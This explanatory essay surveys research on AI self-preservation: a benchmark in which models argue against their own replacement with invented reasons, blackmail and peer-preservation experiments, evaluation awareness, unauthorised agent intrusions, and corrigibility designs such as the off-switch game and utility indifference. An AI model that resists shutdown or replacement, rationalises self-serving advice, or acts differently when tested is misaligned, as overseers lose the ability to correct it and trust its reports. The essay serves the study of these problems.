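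The reviewers found only two studies of self-preservation that met their criteria for inclusion. One was Anthropic's study of sixteen models. The other, from 2024, tested whether Claude models would act to protect their existing preferences from retraining. This behavior was much less common when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat. Because protecting preferences is different from avoiding shutdown, the review included only one study of shutdown. Both studies scored "caution" on all three questions, and the reviewers called self-preservation "weakly plausible". They meant that the evidence for it has serious weaknesses, not that it is improbable. Stricter scoring would have lowered their verdict to "speculative", and generous scoring would not have raised it.

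This verdict is more persuasive because three of the six reviewers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which elsewhere calls shutdown resistance a "basic drive". The reviewers also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. But their search ended in August 2025, so the review leaves out peer preservation and the Stuttgart and Oxford study. They also point out that the two studies they found tested only sudden crises. A model that quietly gathered resources over several months to become harder to remove would not have shown up in either.

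*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in 2025 it had not seen agentic misalignment in the actual deployment of Claude. The article also describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. The study found 698 cases, or about 0.4%, in which a system acted against the user's intentions or behaved deceptively. That figure covers every kind of misconduct, so the rate for resisting shutdown must be lower.

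Most of the models in these experiments have since been replaced by newer ones. Kimi K3, the newest model in the replication of the peer study, also protected its peers, and noted in most transcripts that this conflicted with its instructions. In their follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, Potter and colleagues reproduced peer preservation in two real programming tools, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, so the effect does not depend entirely on the original simulated office.

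During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The replication cites the incident as a real case of agents taking unauthorised actions to help their peers, since they had set up a message board and worked together. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded in August 2026 that the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to understand how the evaluation was scored. On that account, the agents were trying to get a better result on their task, and self-preservation played little part.

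## Whether more reasoning makes language models less self-preserving

Companies train chatbots to deny that they want to survive, so asking a model directly reveals little about how it would behave. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) instead tested models for inconsistency by asking each one to judge the same software upgrade twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. A model that relied only on the evidence would make the same recommendation both times. They also ran a few models with different amounts of reasoning, which helps show whether reasoning weakens a model's bias towards itself.

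### The same upgrade in two roles

Migliarini and colleagues generated 1,000 scenarios, each set in a workplace such as a clinic or a finance department. Each scenario gives the scores of the current system and its replacement on three to five standard tests. The replacement's average score is always higher, by up to five percentage points. In one scenario, the current system scores about 76% and 61% on two coding tests and 81% on a reasoning test, while the replacement scores 84%, 62% and 86%.

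The model makes two recommendations for each scenario, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows how often two models produced each one, as a percentage of scenarios:

| As the current system | As the replacement | Outcome | gpt-oss-20b | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | Upgrade | Consistent | 41.4 | 66.3 |
| Keep | Keep | Consistent | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| Keep | Upgrade | Self-preservation | 54.8 | 3.7 |
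| Upgrade | Keep | Self-deprecation | 0.9 | 23.7 |

In the scenario above, a consistent model would give the same recommendation in both roles, either to upgrade or to keep the old system because the gain was too small to justify switching. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b instead recommended itself in both roles. As the current system, it acknowledged that the replacement did better on every test but advised the company not to switch, because the replacement might fit less well with the company's safety and audit procedures, which nobody had mentioned. As the replacement, it recommended the switch. A self-deprecating model would have recommended the other system each time.

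The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model favours itself in both roles. It was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models, and the highest was 77.7%, for a version of Grok 4 that doesn't reason before answering. A model that answered at random would score 25%, but it would argue against itself in both roles just as often. Since gpt-oss-20b hardly ever argued against itself, its self-preservation rate of 54.8% can't be mostly noise.

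### Bias towards a role or towards survival

A model could show a high rate without any wish to keep running, because it might argue for whichever side it is on, as a lawyer argues for a client. The instructions give the model a role, and two of the twelve descriptions of the current system explicitly tell it to speak as that system or in the first person.

Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to compare the two systems as an outside evaluator, to find out which role distorted their judgement. As the replacement, gpt-oss-20b agreed with its own neutral verdict in about 81% of scenarios, but as the current system it agreed in only 51%. The researchers conclude that the inconsistency comes mainly from resisting replacement. However, the replacement always has the better average score, so a model that always argued for it would often be right. The comparison therefore can't show that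 the bias is weaker when the model is the replacement.

Changing the stakes is a better test of a survival drive, which should make a model resist more when rejection means shutdown. When the researchers added a warning that the rejected system would be shut down or permanently decommissioned, the self-preservation rate rose by only 1.4 points in one model and fell in the other two they tested.

Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the current system lowered the rate by 9 to 18 points. The models may have treated such a successor as a continuation of themselves, which would resemble a father protecting his daughter. But a fine-tuned version should also be easier to install, which gives a model a good practical reason to accept it.

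### The same model with more reasoning

The best evidence that reasoning reduces the bias comes from models whose amount of reasoning can be adjusted without changing their weights. The self-preservation rate of gpt-oss-20b was 69.8% on its low reasoning setting, 54.8% on medium and 37.9% on high. For Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, the rate was 85.6% with its chain of thought switched off and 41.6% with it on.

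A larger model, Qwen3-30B, comes in an "Instruct" version, which answers directly, and a "Thinking" version, which reasons first. The Instruct version's rate was 76.6%, and the Thinking version's was 33.2%. This comparison is weaker because Alibaba trained the two versions differently and because the Thinking version's results varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 14.9 points). Still, in the role of the current system, the Thinking version made the same recommendation as it did in a neutral role in 68% of scenarios, compared with 32% for the Instruct version.

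When the models were told to accept replacement willingly if a superior model emerged, the Thinking version's rate fell to 3.2%, while the Instruct version's fell only to 32.1%. Migliarini and colleagues take the Instruct version's remaining rate as evidence that self-preservation competes with explicit instructions. But the instruction covers only a "superior" model, so a model that dismissed a lead of one or two points as trivial could keep its place without disobeying. Reasoning may have helped simply by making the Thinking version compare the scores before it applied the instruction.

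Reasoning helped somewhat less when keeping the current system was dangerous. In another version of the test, the current system was known to write more code with security flaws than its replacement but was otherwise equally capable. The Instruct version of Qwen3-30B favoured itself in 78.4% of these scenarios and the Thinking version in 46.0%.

### Reasoning models that still favour themselves

How a company trains its models seems to matter more than whether they reason. Among the 23 models, the 13 that reasoned had a lower average rate than the other 10 (40% compared with 48%) but a higher median (44% compared with 41%). GPT-5.1-Chat scored 20.3% and GPT-5.2-Chat scored 61.3%, though both reason. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 13.8% without reasoning first.

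A chain of thought can also make the bias more persuasive. In one example, the replacement was better on all four tests. The model noted this in its reasoning, then planned its reply: "I should mention stability, interpretability, and integration costs to argue for retention." The scenario contained no information about any of the three. The model then recommended keeping itself, partly because of these supposed advantages.

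Switching costs are often real, and the outside evaluator also tended to keep the old system when the replacement's lead was small. These arguments about cost look like rationalisation, though, because the same models dismissed the costs when they were the replacement. The bias was strongest when the lead was under two points, where either recommendation was easy to defend, and it shrank as the lead grew. Models also reasoned their way to harmful or disobedient acts in the tests on blackmail and peer preservation. This fits Hume's view that reason only finds the means to what an agent already wants.

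Some models seemed to consider their own motives. Migliarini and colleagues searched the models' outputs for phrases such as "conflict of interest" and "my own bias". One model wrote, "I might have a self-preservation instinct? Not exactly; but I should be objective." Such phrases appeared in 42.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's outputs, 10.1% of DeepSeek-R1's, and very few of most other models'. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the lowest self-preservation rates, but DeepSeek-R1's was about 50%. Noticing a conflict of interest may help a model discount it, but two models are too few to show this, and the same training could have produced both the phrases and Claude Haiku 4.5's low rate.

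### Claude Sonnet's low score

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, averaging 3.5% over three runs, but its recommendations didn't depend only on the evidence. Across all rows of the table above, it recommended the upgrade in 90% of scenarios when it was the system due for replacement, but in only 70% when it was the replacement. It contradicted itself in more than a quarter of scenarios, usually by favouring the other system.

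Migliarini and colleagues found the same tendency when they used the real names and published scores of commercial models. As the system in use, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly every rival in 51% to 100% of trials. One of these rivals, a version of GPT-5, had scored 68.6% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with Claude's 83.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, accepted its own successor in 89% of trials but Claude in only 27%, although Claude's scores were better than Gemini's.

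The researchers suggest that Anthropic's safety training may have overcorrected. Deference is safer than resistance if the only concern is whether people can turn a system off. But a company that asked a deferential model for advice could end up with a worse system, and an attacker might persuade the model to hand its work to a malicious one. If the model had no drive to stay in place, its deference also did not involve overriding one.

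### Models that know it is a test

More reasoning also gives a model more chance to realise that it is being tested and to work out which answer the researchers want. When Migliarini and colleagues told two versions of Qwen3-30B that they were in an evaluation, the Thinking version's self-preservation rate fell by 13.5 points, while the Instruct version's rose by 2.1 points. The researchers think the reasoning model may have recognised the test and adjusted its behaviour.

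This result is less clear than it looks, partly because the fall is smaller than the standard deviation of the model's ordinary runs. The model's rate also fell by 13.4 points when the researchers added that nobody knew how well it performed, which doesn't mention a test. It fell by only 8.6 points when they said that they were assessing its self-preservation instincts, although that should have been the strongest hint of a test.

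The researchers also tried steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, they suppressed a pattern of activity associated with recognising a test. If the model had been showing less self-preservation because it recognised the test, this should have raised its self-preservation rate, but the rate barely changed, from 56.7% to 56.2%. Strengthening the pattern lowered the rate to 39.9%. So recognising a test can make this model less self-preserving, but it probably didn't do so in the runs without steering. In the Thinking version of Qwen3-30B, the rate fell whether the researchers strengthened or suppressed the pattern, which is hard to interpret.

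Most models mentioned being tested in fewer than 1% of their outputs, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But without being asked, it mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Counting only these mentions would have suggested that the newer model was less aware. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

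### Training models to reason from principles

Developers can also train models to reason from written principles. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, tried this with the models o3 and o4-mini. They gave the models a short set of rules against covert action, such as secretly withholding or distorting information, and trained them to think about the rules before acting. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

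The tests covered deception in general, not just self-preservation, and evaluation awareness again complicates the result. The models' chains of thought often mentioned that the task might be a test. The researchers found that this awareness made covert action less likely, so they could not rule out that the training worked partly by making the models better at recognising tests.

Training on reasons can also strengthen self-preservation, as de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,362 answers to questions such as whether it was alive or when a company should retire an AI system. Another model, GPT-4.1, wrote the answers to follow the principle that the assistant's continued operation is a central value. It then rewrote them to give more explicit reasons for the assistant to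 keep operating, such as unfinished work and what it had learned about its users. Another set of answers still recommended continued operation but without expressing any personal stake.

De la Fuente and Conmy trained the model separately on each set of answers. They then tested it in 36 conversations about matters such as shutdown and replacement, and another model scored the conversations for self-preservation from 1 to 10. Training on the rewritten answers, which gave the most explicit reasons, produced the strongest self-preservation. In one conversation, which scored 8, the model was a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. The user kept asking for a short note about an incident, but the model recommended keeping itself available and pointed out how much it knew about troubleshooting.

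The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the answers gave no reasons, because even those without a personal stake gave practical ones, such as disruption to users. A simpler experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy included answers without reasons. They trained a model on maths solutions that put the final answer in a box, then asked it about other subjects. It boxed only 10.3% of its answers. When every training solution began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. Stating a reason evidently helped the behaviour spread to new situations, although a sentence that didn't mention boxing also raised the figure, to 62.5%, which the researchers cannot explain.

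The same paper examines an attempt to train a model to be less attached to itself. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on about 10,000 answers in which Claude reasoned from a philosophy of impermanence. They tested it in fictional scenarios where a model could commit murder or smuggle something out of a computer system for its own ends. The original model did so in roughly 40% to 46% of trials. When de la Fuente and Conmy repeated the training, the rate fell to about 2% or 3%.

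When De la Fuente and Conmy further trained Li and colleagues' published model on unrelated, harmless questions, it lost as much as 88% of its improvement. Another version, which had also trained on synthetic documents before it learned from the answers, lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run. If an argument had persuaded the model, training on unrelated subjects should not have undone the improvement, so the model had probably acquired a habit of reasoning in a particular way.

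### Whether the chain of thought causes the decision

A chain of thought might only justify a decision the model has already made, which *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls post-hoc reasoning.

In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues found evidence of this in a simpler decision, whether a model should use a software tool or reply in words. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and it predicted the decision with high accuracy before the model had written any reasoning. The researchers then used steering to push the model towards the opposite choice. This changed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the model often justified the new choice in its chain of thought. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available set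 the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music, but after steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

Reasoning didn't protect the model from this interference. In one set of tests, the strongest push towards using a tool changed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when it reasoned and 29% when it didn't. Similarly, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one answer. They could use a model's internal activity before it began to reason to predict whether it would switch to the hinted answer. These predictions were about as accurate as those another model made after reading the whole chain of thought.

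Other models seem to decide as they reason. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model trained to reason about whether to intervene. For most of the chain of thought, a probe could predict the model's decision little better than was possible from the text alone, and the decision became clear only near the end. Even an accurate early prediction doesn't prove that a model has already decided. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns against confusing a signal of the final answer with a signal of the word the model is about to write. Similarly, a person's first inclination may predict their decision quite well, even if they sometimes change their mind.

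Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, directly tested the effect of reasoning about self-preservation. They ran Anthropic's blackmail scenario on four open models and collected 20 chains of thought per model that ended in blackmail. They removed one sentence at a time and let the model continue from that point 100 times. If the model later expressed the same idea, they removed it again. They then measured how much the mix of outcomes changed, where outcomes ranged from explicit blackmail to accepting the shutdown.

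Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" made almost no difference and were the easiest kind to remove. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were closer to rationalisations than to causes, but add that this is not definitive evidence about self-preservation, because a motive could influence a model without appearing in its text.

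A chain of thought can influence what a model does, at least when the model might have written the sentences in it anyway. When Macar and colleagues wrote sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns about blackmail and inserted them into the chains of thought, the models mostly behaved as before. When the researchers instead had a model generate alternatives until it produced such a sentence itself, blackmail fell much more, in some cases to zero.

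Switching off Qwen3-8B's reasoning doubled its self-preservation rate in the two-role benchmark, which also suggests that reasoning reduces self-preservation. But the result doesn't show whether reasoning lowered the rate by revealing the model's own bias or only by making its comparison of the scores more careful.

Macar and colleagues' method could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could collect cases in which a model in the role of the current system notices its conflict of interest and recommends the upgrade, then remove every sentence about the conflict and let the model continue. Suppose it recommended the upgrade in 90% of continuations with those sentences and 50% without them (invented figures). If removing sentences about the scores made much less difference, noticing the conflict would be an important cause of the recommendation. If the rate stayed at 90% without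 the sentences about the conflict, those sentences probably had little effect on the recommendation.

Researchers could also move part of a chain of thought from one role to another. In a similar experiment with multiple-choice questions, Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written after a misleading hint and gave it to the same model without the hint. The more of it they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. In the two-role benchmark, researchers could give the current system's reasoning to the outside evaluator. If the evaluator then began to recommend keeping the old system, the reasoning itself would be transmitting the bias.

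Even if noticing the conflict changed the model's recommendation, that would count as an override only if the bias was still active when the model noticed it. Researchers could check this by stopping the model just before it mentions the conflict and asking for an immediate answer. If it usually chose to keep itself at that point, but recommended the upgrade when allowed to finish, its reasoning would have overridden the bias.

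## Whether an AI could be built without the drive and remain so

An AI that overrides a bias towards itself has to do so every time the bias is active. If its reasoning succeeds 99.9% of the time, it has about a 63% chance of failing at least once over 1,000 independent occasions. An AI with no self-preservation drive would avoid this problem, just as a skin cell that dismantles itself on a signal doesn't have to overcome a wish to live.

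In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues prefer removing an AI's motive to resist correction to restraining an AI that has one. They argue that if a toaster burns the bread, its makers shouldn't add a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. An AI cleverer than its makers might get round any restraint, and a program that searches for ways to harm its makers is dangerous even if they expect the search to fail. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Such an AI lets its makers change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and creates new AI systems only if those are corrigible too.

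An AI built without a self-preservation drive can still have an instrumental reason to stay running. Most proposals therefore involve designing goals that give an AI neither an intrinsic nor an instrumental reason to resist shutdown.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) proposes making the AI unsure what people want. In the game, a robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a human overseer. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know exactly what that is.

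Suppose the action is worth +10 to the overseer with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for an overseer who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the overseer will allow the action only if it is good. The robot should leave its off switch alone, because the overseer's decision reflects something the robot doesn't know.

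Now suppose that she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. If the robot waits, it gets +10 with probability 0.6(1 − *e*) and −10 with probability 0.4*e*, so waiting is worth

6 − 10*e*.

Waiting is worth more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. If her choices are no better than a coin toss, waiting is worth 1, so the robot does better by bypassing her.

The limit of 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts at once, so in this example the robot defers only to an overseer more reliable than itself. If it became 95% sure that the action was good, it would bypass any overseer who erred more than 5% of the time. As the robot learns what people want, its reason to defer gets weaker unless its overseers also become more reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to defer, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let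 the child switch it off.

In the original calculations for the off-switch game, the overseer errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Making the robot as unsure as possible about what people want wouldn't solve the problem, because it would then have no idea which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the resulting loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. The robot might also have other ways to learn what people want, in which case it could disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

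Soares and colleagues object that an AI is uncertain only about what its designers left open. Suppose the designers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by complaining if it does something alarming. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

### Utility indifference

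Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. This doesn't make the AI safe, because it could take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to what the detonator does.

In the version that Soares and colleagues examine, an agent pursues its normal goal until someone presses a shutdown button, and then pursues the goal of shutting down. If it expects a utility of 10 from carrying on and 3 from shutting down, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it expects 15 from shutting down, it has a reason to make them press it, perhaps by behaving dangerously. The designers therefore adjust the utility of shutting down, adding 7 in the first case and subtracting 5 in the second, so that the agent expects 10 either way. The agent then gains nothing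 by changing the chance that someone presses the button, and it will shut down if someone does.

The correction creates problems of its own. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and could make the machinery stop on a shutdown command by working slightly longer. It won't spend the extra time, because the correction makes up for anything it would lose in a shutdown.

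The correction can also reward the agent for manipulating the button. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the agent gets 10, so the correction would also give it 10 whenever the arm pressed the button. The agent would therefore value building the arm at 10, although heads is no more likely than before. A more powerful agent might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it had bad luck, so that people would shut it down.

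Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might remove the incentive to build the arm, but that the problem with the machinery would be harder to fix. They knew of no solution that met all their requirements. Even "shutting down" is hard to define for an AI halfway through constructing a building, since stopping at once could endanger people nearby.

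### Preferences only between runs of the same length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem that helps explain why it is so difficult to build an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone. Thorstad describes an agent that can leave the button alone, prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways and that it cares only about outcomes, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Such an agent will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers the outcome with the button unpressed, and will press the button if it prefers the other outcome. An agent that leaves the button alone must therefore have no preference between the two.

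A slight improvement to one option ends exact indifference, so someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee will choose the tea if it comes with a biscuit. But someone who can't choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician probably still can't after learning that lawyers earn slightly more than she thought. Philosophers call preferences with such gaps incomplete. Thornley proposes an AI that has preferences only between runs of the same length. It would prefer three coins to one in a two-step game, but would have no preference between three coins in two steps and ten coins in five.

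In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to behave this way. The agents moved around a grid to collect coins and could press a button to delay the end of the game. Training rewarded them for varying how long the game lasted and for collecting as many coins as possible at each length. According to Thorstad, the agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad objects that these agents give up too much. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent always delays the end and gets 100, while one that chooses each length half the time averages 50.5. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness gives both agents a perfect score, because it compares each game only with the best possible game of the same length. The loss could be smaller in practice, since people could often decide how long an agent runs.

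A greater safety concern is that these agents delay shutdown about half the time when they lose nothing by delaying. Thornley answers that resisting shutdown normally means giving something up. If blocking a shutdown would leave the agent with one fewer coin however long the game lasts, it should leave the button alone. The grid experiments show that training can produce such preferences in very small worlds, which is still far from producing them in a language model.

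### Agents that seek shutdown

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its makers would prevent it from shutting down until it had done useful work, for example by locking the shutdown button in a safe with a code. If the AI became good enough at hacking to break the code, it would open the safe and switch itself off instead of using this skill against people.

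Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing. Designers could define it as computing use below some threshold. Shutdown is also hard to pursue to excess. An AI that has to make 1,000 paperclips might keep making and recounting them to be more certain it has succeeded, but an AI that has shut down can do nothing more.

The main difficulty, which Soares and colleagues had already raised, is that such an AI has a reason to manipulate or frighten people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that its makers could start again with a new version for which misbehaving was a worse route to shutdown than helping. The makers might also respond to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, leaving the AI running with too little computing power to do anything. This is a good answer for an AI that draws disturbing pictures when asked for cute animals,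 but it is much less reassuring if the AI's first attempt to frighten people does serious harm.

Training might also produce a slightly different goal. The AI could come to value pressing the button for its own sake, and disable the shutdown so it could keep pressing. Or it might regard its copies as itself and try to destroy them all.

### Existential indifference

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, argues that designers should remove the value an AI places on its own continuation, instead of making an AI with that value obey people. Mao compares two states of the world, *s* and *s*′, that are identical except that the AI is running in only one of them. If *U* is the value the AI gives to a state and *G* measures how well the state achieves its goal, the AI is existentially indifferent when

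*U*(*s*) − *U*(*s*′) = *G*(*s*) − *G*(*s*′).

In other words, running has no value to the AI beyond what it contributes to the goal.

An AI that meets this definition has no self-preservation drive but may still have an instrumental reason to resist shutdown. The AI that had to build a database overnight expected a value of 9 from preventing its shutdown and 7 from allowing it, and neither figure included any value for being on. Mao accepts that an indifferent AI may resist a shutdown that would unjustifiably set back its goal. To prevent this, Mao suggests barring the AI from treating its own existence as something it can change when planning. But a capable AI might evade this restriction by planning for "task continuity" or "resource availability" instead, and Mao calls this an open problem.

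Mao takes the idea partly from clinical accounts of suicidal crises, and misleadingly claims that people in them are freed from self-serving distortions. Such crises distort people's thinking, and they usually pass with time and help. The definition doesn't depend on this comparison.

Mao's evidence comes from 600 short texts written by six models. None of the 300 texts by Claude models contained explicit phrases about wanting to continue or improve, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. But when Mao scored the texts by meaning instead of exact phrases, Claude's seemed to express more attachment to goals than GPT-4o's. Training a small Llama model on 500 texts about accepting its own impermanence moved its scores in the intended direction. These results show how models describe themselves, not what they would do, and Mao accepts that a model could learn to sound calm about its end while keeping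 a hidden preference to continue.

### Changing a model's activations

Developers could also try to change a model's choice while it runs. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, tested this on a very small language model. In invented scenarios, the model chose between KEEP, which left a process running, and STOP, which accepted the process's shutdown. The model was given each scenario twice, with the order of the two answers reversed.

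Davaripour used 24 training scenarios to find the change to the model's internal activity that would best favour STOP over KEEP. A separate classifier detected whether a new scenario involved a shutdown. If it did and the model was more likely to answer KEEP, the program tried the change at five strengths, starting with the weakest. It used the first strength that switched the answer to STOP without making the model much less likely to give a valid answer.

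In the final test, the procedure changed only 2 of the 84 KEEP answers it could have changed, which raised the share of STOP answers in shutdown scenarios from 39.6% to 40.6%. In an earlier validation test, it changed 2 of 39. None of the 192 answers to unrelated questions changed, even though the classifier mistook 8 of the 96 unrelated scenarios for shutdowns. But a procedure that changes so few answers is unlikely to have many side effects.

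All four changed answers concerned the model's own shutdown, and each changed in only one of the two answer orders. In the other order, the model had already chosen STOP. The method may therefore have changed a few close decisions without removing any general disposition. Davaripour also points out that trying five strengths gives the method several chances to succeed, so a fair test would give another method the same number of attempts.

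Even much stronger steering would leave the model's weights unchanged. If the weights contained a disposition to resist shutdown, steering could counteract it but not remove it, and the disposition would return as soon as someone turned the steering off.

### Whether an AI would keep its indifference

An AI that can examine and modify itself might not stay as its makers built it. A disposition is reflectively stable if an agent that thought about it and could remove it would choose to keep it. The goal in Arbital's *Utility indifference* is a reflectively stable off switch, one that an AI would want to preserve even if it could rewrite itself.

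The argument that indifference to shutdown would not last starts from the AI's other goals. Suppose the AI building the database has a built-in disposition to allow shutdown, which gives it an expected value of 7. When it examines this disposition, it calculates that the expected value would be 9 without it. If the AI values only finished databases, the disposition is a defect, and the AI should remove it as long as doing so loses less than the 2 it would gain. The AI doesn't need to fear being switched off to reach this conclusion.

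The proposals differ in how well they would survive this kind of examination. An agent with utility indifference gains nothing by removing its shutdown behaviour, but it has no reason to protect that behaviour either, so it would drop it as soon as keeping it became slightly inconvenient. An agent with Thornley's preferences seems similar, because it doesn't care whether rewriting itself would make it run for longer. A shutdown-seeking AI would hold on to its goal most firmly. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it might resist attempts to remove the goal, since without it the AI would be less likely to shut down. That resistance would make the AI hard to correct, even though it would be easy to switch off.

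One reply is that accepting shutdown can be part of what an AI values. Thorstad compares this with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than drop it, but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an AI might prefer finishing the database to shutting down, yet prefer shutting down once someone has asked it to. Thornley's theorem doesn't cover such an AI, because the theorem assumes that the agent doesn't mind having tampered with the button.

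Suppose the AI counts ignoring a shutdown request as a loss of 5. Ignoring the request is then worth 9 − 5 = 4, less than the 7 it expects from allowing the shutdown. The AI could also consider deleting this penalty from its values. But it would judge that plan by its current values, and would predict that its later self would ignore the request. The plan would therefore also be worth 4 at most, so the AI would keep the penalty.

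This works only if the value is strong enough. If the database were worth 100, resisting would be worth 100 − 1 − 5 = 94 and allowing the shutdown 70. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for non-Archimedean values, which are roughly values that no amount of anything else can outweigh. But Soares and colleagues warn that an AI that put its shutdown behaviour above everything else might use enormous resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

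Mao also warns that an AI that values its own indifference has a reason to protect it, possibly even from its developers. Mao would therefore make indifference a fixed part of the design that the AI does not care about and that people monitor from outside. Alternatively, the AI could value respecting its overseers' decisions, including a decision to change that value. It would then protect the value from accidents but not from its overseers, though it would still have to judge who its legitimate overseers were.

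The reply also assumes that the AI judges changes to itself by its present values. If Southan, Ward and Semler are right that rationality doesn't require an agent to protect its goals, then rationality doesn't require an AI to protect the goal of respecting shutdown either.

For present models, further training is a more immediate threat than self-examination. It can undo most of the effect of earlier training, as it did with Li and colleagues' less self-attached model. Developers would therefore need to retest for shutdown resistance after each round of training. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests for it by inserting a shutdown request into a recording of an AI agent at work and letting the agent check that the request is genuine before it decides whether to stop.

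### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct, retrain or shut it down. Claude may object and refuse to take part in work it considers wrong, but it should not resist through deception, sabotage or escape. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to put this above its other ethical judgements, because training might have given it bad values that nobody has noticed. The company accepts that Claude would then allow a shutdown even when resisting would be right.

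Anthropic explains its reasons and hopes that Claude will share them, but it wants the priority to hold even if Claude finds the reasons unconvincing. If this works, accepting shutdown will be one of the model's values and won't depend on how well it reasons in a given case. The constitution encourages Claude to think afresh about memory and continuity, without assuming that they mean the same for it as for a person, but it doesn't ask Claude to be indifferent to its own existence.

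The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, takes the simpler approach of ruling out self-preservation and avoiding shutdown as goals a model may pursue for their own sake.

In November 2025 Anthropic also promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring each model, it will interview the model and record any preferences it has about future models, though it did not promise to act on them. Its reasons included that Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and that models might have interests that matter morally.

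Keeping the weights makes retirement reversible, so a model whose goal is to preserve its weights should have less reason to resist. It does little for a model whose goal is to finish a task or keep its role, and it can't reassure a model that doesn't believe its weights will be kept. If developers later trained models on the interviews, those models could become more self-preserving, because a retiring model might give reasons to keep operating like those that had this effect on de la Fuente and Conmy's small model.
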